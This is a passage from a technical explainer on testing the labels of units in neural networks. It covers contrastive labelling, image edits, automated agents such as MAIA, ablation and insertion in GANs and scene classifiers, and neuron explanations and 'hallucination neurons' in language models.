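The same thing happened on a larger scale with pictures of skin lesions, whose embeddings in CLIP-style models are all similar. The average similarity between strong and contrastive images was 0.96. For a pair with that similarity, full subtraction leaves a vector of length $\sqrt{1 - 0.96^2} = 0.28$, so small accidental differences make up much of what remains. With the fixed vocabulary, the method did worse than CLIP-Dissect (a correlation of 0.12 against 0.21). With $\gamma = 0.5$ and labels that GPT-5.2 proposed from both sets of images, it did best, at 0.25.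 In one case, every other method's label described the kind of close-up photograph or some other conspicuous feature, while Contrastive Semantic Projection gave the label "longitudinal nail streaks". The contrastive images were the same kind of close-up, so the photographic technique couldn't explain the response.

The method doesn't alter images, so it can only use contrasts already in the dataset. For the filter driven by rails, the ideal comparison image is a train without rails. If the dataset has none, the nearest weakly activating image might be a bus. Subtracting it removes what vehicles have in common but doesn't help determine whether the filter responds to trains or rails. The researchers list this as a limitation and suggest generating the missing images.

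### Edited images

An image-editing model can erase the train, the rails or both from a photograph of a train on rails, which gives all four combinations of the two with the same sky, platform and lighting. LINE removes only the labelled object from pictures that activate the unit, then measures how far the activation falls. A large fall is good evidence that something in the erased region matters, but without a second edit that removes the rival concept, it doesn't show how much the rival matters. For example, a filter that needs both the train and the rails would respond much less once the train was erased, even though the rails matter too.

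*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024) introduced MAIA, which automates the whole process. MAIA is a vision-language model with tools for finding the images that activate a unit most, generating new images and editing existing ones. It writes its own experiments and uses the results to choose the next one. MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* gives the example of a neuron for which the images that activate it most show people in formal clothes and close-ups of chins and necks. MAIA generated three hypotheses, that the neuron responds to facial expressions, chins or neckties, and tested each separately. Adding a bow tie to a picture of a face raised the activation.

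This intervention leaves the face unchanged, so it rules out the explanation that the face alone is responsible, but it covers only half of the two-by-two test. Adding a bow tie to a face would raise the activation just as much if the neuron responds to ties only when there is a chin above them. Testing a bow tie on a table would distinguish that neuron from one that responds to ties anywhere.

Checking whether such an agent reaches the right answer requires units with a known driver. The MAIA researchers built synthetic neurons, artificial units that respond to a concept chosen in advance. MAIA's descriptions of these neurons and of units from real networks were comparable to those of human experts. The synthetic neurons are an easier test than real filters in one respect, because each has a driver that can be put into words.

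Researchers still use this approach. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) builds on MAIA's code, replaces the original GPT-4 model with a newer one, and lets the agent reuse the results of earlier experiments. The agent can edit images from a written instruction to create what the researchers call controlled counterfactuals. *AnyBottle* (October 2026) uses a MAIA-style agent whose instructions cover confounders directly. The agent has to test whether the unit still responds when the colour is changed or removed, and it has to list the attributes that the unit does not need. This is useful because a description that omits colour doesn't show whether anyone tested it. However, the same instructions make the images that activate the unit most strongly the agent's main evidence. If all of those images show a train on rails, the agent has to think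 of the rails as a possible driver before it can test them.

An editing model may fail to remove the object, change other things, or leave smudges and unnatural edges that the filter responds to. A sham edit, which erases an unrelated part of the image, can measure the effect of these artefacts. Suppose erasing the train lowers the activation from 10 to 3, and erasing a patch of sky of the same size lowers it from 10 to 9.5. Then artefacts probably account for about 0.5 of the fall and the train for the remaining 6.5. If erasing the sky lowered the activation to 4, the test would show almost nothing about trains.

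Removing an object's pixels may also not remove it from the network's representation. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) reports that vision encoders may still infer a concept from its context. For example, an empty track beside a crowded platform might still activate a train filter. If the surroundings are enough to activate the filter, they are part of what drives it, so the activation is a real effect of context and not a sign that the edit failed.

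### Scenes built from scratch

Scenes drawn by a program, such as the coloured and textured shapes in the Elements dataset, avoid artefacts and unwanted backgrounds because the programmer decides what each picture contains. All four cells are equally easy to produce, and the correct answer is known. But drawn scenes are less realistic, so a network trained on photographs may respond differently to drawn trains, and a network trained on drawn shapes is not the network that people want to explain. Drawn scenes are therefore best for checking whether a labelling method can find a known driver, while edited photographs are better for testing a particular filter.

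Even with complete control over the picture, an experimenter can't show a concept without another concept that it requires. Trains without rails are rare but possible, whereas every sheep is an animal, so a two-by-two test of "sheep" against "animal" has only three cells. Three are enough here. If the filter averages 10 on sheep, 9 on cows and goats, and 2 on scenes without animals, "animal" describes it better than "sheep". Nearly every sheep has a woolly four-legged body and few other things do, so to separate those two concepts an experimenter has to edit the images, for example by adding wool to a dog or removing it from a sheep. If neither concept can appear without the other, the two words describe the same set of pictures, and no experiment on the filter's response can distinguish them.

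## Removing or forcing a filter to test what it does

Editing an image shows what makes a filter respond. To find out how that response affects the network's output, researchers keep the image the same and change the filter's activation. In an ablation, they set the activation to zero at every position, run the rest of the network as usual, and compare the output with the original. They can also force the filter on by giving it a high activation, whatever the image shows.

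Removing or forcing a filter's activation takes effect after the filter has responded to the image, so it tests how the network uses the response and gives no direct evidence about what caused it. Suppose a filter's activation is 10 on a photograph of a boat, and the network's score for "boat" falls from 9 to 6 when researchers replace the 10 with zero. The fall shows that the network uses the activation as evidence for a boat. It doesn't show whether the hull or the water produced the 10, because the layers before the filter work the same way in both runs.

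Setting a filter to zero can also change the output just because later layers have rarely received that value. This is more likely for a filter that is nearly always on than for one that is off at most positions, which is often at zero anyway.

### Removing trees from generated pictures

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the units act before the picture exists. If a unit's high activations coincide with trees in the finished pictures and the label "tree" is right, the unit should help to draw the trees. Changing the unit tests this directly, as Bau and colleagues did in *GAN Dissection*, which also compared automatic labels with people's descriptions.

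They intervened on a layer of activations that the rest of the generator, $f$, turns into a picture. To ablate a set of units $U$, they set its activations to zero. To insert it, they set each unit to a constant $k$, its mean activation at places where the generator normally draws the concept. If $r_{\text{rest}}$ stands for all the activations they left alone, the two altered pictures are

$$x_a = f(0,\, r_{\text{rest}}) \qquad x_i = f(k,\, r_{\text{rest}})$$

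A segmentation model then marks the pixels $s_c$ that show the concept $c$ in each picture. The average causal effect is the difference between the two pictures, relative to how much of the concept the generator draws without any intervention:

$$\delta_{U \to c} = \frac{E[s_c(x_i)] - E[s_c(x_a)]}{E[s_c(x)]}$$

If trees normally cover 10% of the pixels, 24% after insertion and 4% after ablation, the effect is (0.24 − 0.04) / 0.10 = 2. Dividing by the normal coverage makes effects on rare and common objects comparable.

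Objects tend to depend on several units, so Bau and colleagues looked for sets of 20 among the 512 units of a layer. There are about 4 × 10³⁵ such sets, too many to try, so they gave each unit a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly to intervene on it. A partial ablation multiplies the activation by $1 - \alpha$, and a partial insertion moves it the fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards $k$. For a unit with an activation of 8, a $k$ of 20 and an $\alpha$ of 0.25, ablation gives 6 and insertion gives 11. They trained these 512 numbers to maximize the causal effect, with a penalty for large values, and kept the 20 units with the highest $\alpha$. Each $\alpha$ started in proportion to the unit's IoU with the concept, but training could lower it if the unit matched the object without helping to draw it.

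In a generator of church scenes, ablating larger sets of tree units removed more of the trees and left the buildings in place. In a generator of conference rooms, ablating 20 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on which units were chosen. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared. Windows were also hard to remove from bedrooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that a generator has learned to treat some objects as optional and others as part of what defines the scene. In some scenes, ablation replaced windows with similar objects such as paintings, so the ablated units may have affected what filled a rectangle on the wall more than whether the rectangle was there.

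When Bau and colleagues forced 20 door units to activate at a single position, the generator drew doors where there was already a window or brickwork, but none in the sky or on trees. Each door matched the building's style and orientation. The same insertion changed the later layers less near trees and sky than near buildings, so those layers seem to suppress a door that doesn't fit. If the researchers had tried only the sky, they might have concluded that these units had nothing to do with doors.

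Researchers picked out by hand 20 units that seemed to cause visible flaws in generated pictures. Removing them lowered a standard measure of the distance between generated and real pictures from 43.16 to 27.14. Because removing any 20 units might change a picture, the researchers also removed 20 random units as a control, which left the distance almost unchanged at 43.17.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, ran a simpler test on a network that generates pictures of churches. They set the 20 units with the highest IoU for "tree" to zero. Over 10,000 pictures, the number of tree pixels fell by 53.3%, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. This is good evidence for the labels as a group, because they chose the units by their match with trees and measured the effect on trees. Almost half of the tree pixels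 remained, so other units must also help to draw trees.

### Ablation in scene classifiers

Results from classifiers are harder to interpret because a classifier outputs a class, which is usually not the concept in the filter's label. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed units one at a time from networks that classify scenes or objects. They were responding to a finding by Morcos and others that units selective for one class matter little for overall accuracy, so such units seemed hardly worth studying.

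Zhou and colleagues confirmed the finding but showed that overall accuracy hides most of the effect. Removing one unit that responds to beds from an AlexNet lowered its accuracy over 365 kinds of scene from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Every class has the same number of test images, so an overall drop of 0.2 points means the drops across all 365 classes add up to about 73 points, and these two classes account for more than half of that.

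Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the fifth layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. Each figure is the largest drop among 365 classes, with only 200 test images per class, so part of it could be chance. The control was a random rotation of the layer, like the one in Network Dissection. Removing a random direction lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class by less than removing a unit did, so chance can't explain the whole drop.

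The class most affected by removing a unit is a poor label for what the unit detects. Removing the bed unit affected the youth hostel class most, although the unit responds to beds. Removing another unit, which responds to trade signs on a white background, most affected the ambulance, tow truck and pop bottle classes.

A unit's concept scores help predict which class removing it will harm most. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple model on the IoU scores of units from three networks and tested it on units from two others. It correctly predicted the worst-affected class for 38.67% of the units, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing. IoU therefore carries information about a unit's functional role, but the model may be using correlated concepts. A high IoU for "boat" would help predict damage to a class such as "harbour" whether the unit responds to boats or to water.

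Bau and colleagues repeated the test in 2020 on sets of units in a larger network, VGG-16. For each scene class, they ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on the training images. They then removed sets of units and measured accuracy on other images. The task was to tell one class from all the others, where chance accuracy is 50%. These are the results for "ski resort".

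| Units removed | Accuracy on ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important for ski resorts | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing only the top four units reduced accuracy on ski resorts to 64.0%. Across all 365 classes, removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, close to chance. The researchers conclude that the object detectors are not spurious and that the network breaks scene recognition into simpler problems.

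The four most important units for recognising ski resorts detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. All four would also activate for a photograph of an Alpine village. A unit can therefore be essential for recognising something because it detects that thing's usual surroundings.

*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that some units matter for most classes, some for particular classes and some for none. It also reports that a unit's incoming weights indicate its importance, which agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding that the total size of a unit's weights predicts the damage from removing it.

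### Whether small effects count against a label

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, the philosopher Freiesleben (2023) sets a stricter standard for when a unit represents a concept. The unit must activate when the concept is present, and removing or manipulating the unit must remove or change the concept's role in the network's predictions. He allows that representation comes in degrees.

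Freiesleben thinks the evidence from image classifiers fails on both counts. Even the best units shown in the original Network Dissection paper have an IoU of about 30%, and the cut-off is only 4%. On functional role, he puts the average loss of class accuracy from removing a unit at around 8%, with one extreme case of 50%, and calls this relatively small. The paper found up to 37 "airplane" units in a ResNet. He expects removing all 37 would only slightly reduce the network's ability to detect aeroplanes, and he counts this as evidence against the label.

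None of these studies removed the 37 aeroplane units, but results for other sets of units suggest that Freiesleben may be too pessimistic. Zhou and colleagues removed units from AlexNet one at a time, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered accuracy on the class by about 28%, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%, while removing random sets had almost no effect. But these units, like the 20 for ski resorts, were chosen for their effect and not their labels, so the results don't show what removing the aeroplane units would do. In the closest test, researchers chose 20 tree units by label and removed them from the church generator. Freiesleben himself calls GAN Dissection a strong step in the right direction.

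When removing a filter has little effect, the usual explanation is that other filters carry the same information and make up for its loss. Suppose two networks each answer "boat" if the evidence adds up to at least 5, and in each, three filters supply all of it. In the first network, each filter adds 6, so any one is enough. In the second, each adds 2, so all three are needed.

| Filters left | Each adds 6 | Each adds 2 |
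|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18, recognised | 6, recognised |
| 2 | 12, recognised | 4, missed |
| 1 | 6, recognised | 2, missed |
| 0 | 0, missed | 0, missed |

Removing one filter does not harm the first network, although any of its filters can recognise a boat alone. The second network misses every boat if one filter is removed, although none of its filters can recognise a boat alone. The effect of removing a single filter is therefore a poor measure of how much that filter contributes. Removing groups of filters, and testing how well the network does with only a few left, gives a better picture. Bau and colleagues did both for the ski resort class.

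There is some direct evidence for redundancy. Zhou and colleagues trained an AlexNet with channel dropout, which switches off a random half of the fifth layer's units at each training step so that the network can't rely on any one of them. Removing a single unit then did much less damage to the worst-affected class than it did without channel dropout, but the layer also had far fewer units that matched a concept. If the information is spread out so that each unit holds only a fragment, Freiesleben's conclusion about individual units is right, and the small effects aren't being misread. He also cites work by Leavitt and Morcos in which discouraging units from specialising in a class could improve a network's performance.

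Removing a single filter can't show whether it is redundant or irrelevant, so finding no effect is weak evidence against its label. Possible redundancy doesn't support the label either, because copies of a water filter would mask the effect of removing it just as well as copies of a boat filter would.

### How removing a water filter seems to confirm "boat"

A large effect can be just as misleading. Suppose a filter responds to water, but Network Dissection has labelled it "boat". If the network recognises far fewer boats after the filter is removed, the result seems to confirm the wrong label.

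To see why it isn't, suppose that a network outputs "boat" if its score reaches 5. The filter being tested adds 3 whenever it is on. The other filters add 6 for the half of all boats that are large and clear, and 3 for the half that are small or distant. In the test photographs, 95% of the boats are on water and 5% are on land. Other test photographs show water without boats, and a tenth of these include a jetty, for which the other filters wrongly add 3. The table shows how often the network outputs "boat" before and after the removal, for a filter that responds to water and for one that responds to hulls.

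| Photographs | Water filter removed | Hull filter removed |
|---|---|---|
| Boats on water | 100% → 50% | 100% → 50% |
| Boats on land | 50% → 50% | 100% → 50% |
| All boats | 97.5% → 50% | 100% → 50% |
| Water without boats | 10% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

Removing one filter lowers accuracy over all boats by 47.5 points, and removing the other lowers it by 50, so it is hard to distinguish them with an ordinary test set. The difference shows in only two rows. Removing the water filter doesn't affect boats on land and corrects the mistakes about jetties. Removing the hull filter makes the network miss half of the boats on land and changes nothing for empty water.

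A control with random filters would not reveal the error, because removing a random filter would do little harm, and the drop would then look specific to boats. Forcing the filter on doesn't help either, because it adds 3 to the "boat" score whether the filter detects boats or water. Forcing it on would help in a generator, where the picture would show whether the filter draws boats or water.

Photographs of boats on land are also enough to reject the label if the filter does not respond to them. The ablation further shows that the network uses water as evidence for boats. That may matter more to a user than the label, since the network will miss small boats on trailers.

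### Neurons in a language model

The same two questions arise for networks that process text. In 2023, Bills and others used GPT-4 to write short explanations for about 300,000 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. They scored each explanation by having GPT-4 predict the neuron's activations from it and correlating the predictions with the real activations. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 explanations drawn at random from those with a score of at least 0.8, the top 0.6%.

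Their observational mode tests whether a neuron activates on all and only the text its explanation describes. For each explanation, another language model listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put them into sentences. The researchers also searched a large body of text for passages that activate the neuron and checked whether these fit the explanation. On average, neurons activated on 64% of the text that fit their explanations, and only 50% of the text that activated them fit those explanations. The neuron explained as "days of the week" did not activate on a sentence about Thursday but did on one about Philadelphia. The test counts any activation above zero, which probably lowers the second figure.

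Huang and colleagues show how a wrong explanation can still get a high score from GPT-4. The score uses ten passages, five that activate the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but the explanation is "2000 and 2001". If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^5 \approx 0.005$$

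The test would therefore miss the error more than 99% of the time. A boat filter has the same problem when hardly any test photographs show a boat on land.

The intervention mode tests whether the network uses the neuron as the explanation implies. Huang and colleagues swap activations between two inputs instead of setting them to zero. GPT-2 XL might complete "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron represents the year, giving it the value it has for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. This test is more demanding than ablation because the answer has to change in a specific way, not just get worse.

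They ran the test on groups of neurons with similar explanations, such as those about numbers, verbs or places, and on tasks that depend on those concepts, such as naming a country's capital. Neurons that GPT-4 rated as the best examples of a concept did about as well as randomly chosen ones, except for numbers, where they did somewhat better. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the concept did much better in every case. In the first layer, the top 20% of these accounted for 80% of the whole layer's effect. The test can therefore detect neurons that matter, so insensitivity doesn't explain the poor result for GPT-4's choices. The comparison favours the tracking method, though, because that method picked neurons using the test inputs themselves.

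Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour. As with filters, other neurons may carry the same information, and an explanation may correctly describe what activates a neuron even if the chosen tasks don't depend on that neuron. Huang and colleagues accept that a suitable task might exist, but argue that each failure to find one reduces confidence in the explanation.

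Swapping a filter's value between photographs could also identify the water filter. Suppose a small boat on water scores 6, and the filter being tested is given the value it has for a boat on land. A hull filter has the same value in both photographs, so the score stays at 6. If it is the water filter, its value drops to zero, the score falls to 3, and the network fails to detect the boat. The test works only because the second photograph shows a boat without water.

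### Association, selectivity and causal relevance

Some work from 2026 combines tests of the label with tests of functional role. Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, studied a network that processes simulated signals from IceCube, a neutrino telescope in the Antarctic ice. The network condenses each event into 256 numbers, from which a small extra network, called a head, estimates the neutrino's direction. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 1,024 units on these numbers and put the units through three tests:

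1. **Association.** Does the unit separate events with the property from events without it? They choose candidates on one set of events and confirm them on another.
2. **Selectivity.** Does it still do so when the two groups are alike in other respects? They match events on five variables, including total brightness and the number of light pulses.
3. **Causal relevance.** Does removing the unit, or giving it a value from a different kind of event, change a head's output more than the same change to other units that are active about as often?

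The second test controls for confounding. For a boat filter, it would compare photographs with boats to photographs without boats that show the same amount of water. Like ICON, it can't control for a confounder that nobody labelled.

One unit seemed to respond to "clean" events, in which few pulses are of the most noise-prone kind. It separated clean, bright events from noisy, dim ones with an AUC of 0.91, which fell to 0.79 after matching. Because clean events also tend to be brighter, the researchers tested whether the unit separated bright events from dim ones within the clean group. It did, with an AUC of 0.82, so they relabeled it "bright-clean".

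Removing this unit changed the error in the estimated direction by 0.034°, hardly more than the 0.024° from removing comparable units. Replacing all 256 numbers with their averages changed the estimate by 56°. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues then trained a second head on the same 256 numbers to predict the size of the direction error. Removing the bright-clean unit raised the predicted error by about 36%, far more than removing comparable units did. Both results held in all four autoencoders they trained from different starting points. A unit's role therefore depends on which part of the network uses it, and an ablation with no effect on one output doesn't show that the unit has no role.

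Another unit's average activation rose with brightness, but its activation didn't reliably separate bright events from dim ones, and the unit failed the selectivity test. Removing it increased the direction error by 15.0° on bright clean events and 10.9° on dim ones. Someone relying only on association and ablation might have taken this large effect as confirmation that it was a brightness unit. The researchers also varied the unit's activation gradually and found that the error grew whether they raised or lowered it. This would be unlikely if the head used the unit as a measure of brightness, so they conclude that the unit supports the representation as a whole.

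### Checking for correlated units outside the set

Comparing a unit with others that are active equally often doesn't rule out that a different, closely correlated unit would do just as well. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in language models in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*. Earlier work had claimed that a very small set of neurons detects and influences hallucination, meaning answers that the facts don't support.

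The usual method trains a classifier to predict hallucination from all the neurons, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. If two neurons carry nearly the same signal, the penalty tends to keep one of them more or less arbitrarily. Using Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 348,160 such neurons, Cavus and colleagues selected 22 across three sets of questions. They then ran several checks:

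- Of the 22 neurons, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron outside the selected set.
- Repeating the selection on resampled data gave sets whose average overlap, measured as shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set, was between 0.45 and 0.69.
- A different penalty, which spreads weight over correlated neurons, put at most a quarter of the selected ones among its top choices.
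- No neuron appeared in the selections for all three sets of questions, although three recurred when both the questions and the model changed.

Suppressing the selected neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy on general trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%. In a medical version of the model, accuracy on biomedical questions fell from 48.6% to 47.7%. Both drops were statistically significant, and Cavus and colleagues report that suppressing random neurons from the same layers didn't reproduce them. However, trivia accuracy with random neurons suppressed was 48.2%, also below the original 49.6%. If the two figures are comparable, only about 1 of the 2.4 points lost is specific to the selected neurons.

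Cavus and colleagues conclude that the neurons are predictive and have some causal effect, but are not a unique location for hallucination. They propose a stronger control, not yet run, that suppresses neurons highly correlated with the selected ones instead of random neurons. If suppressing these lowered accuracy as much, the selected set would be one of several interchangeable sets. For a filter labelled "boat", the equivalent control would be to remove other filters that are active in the same photographs.
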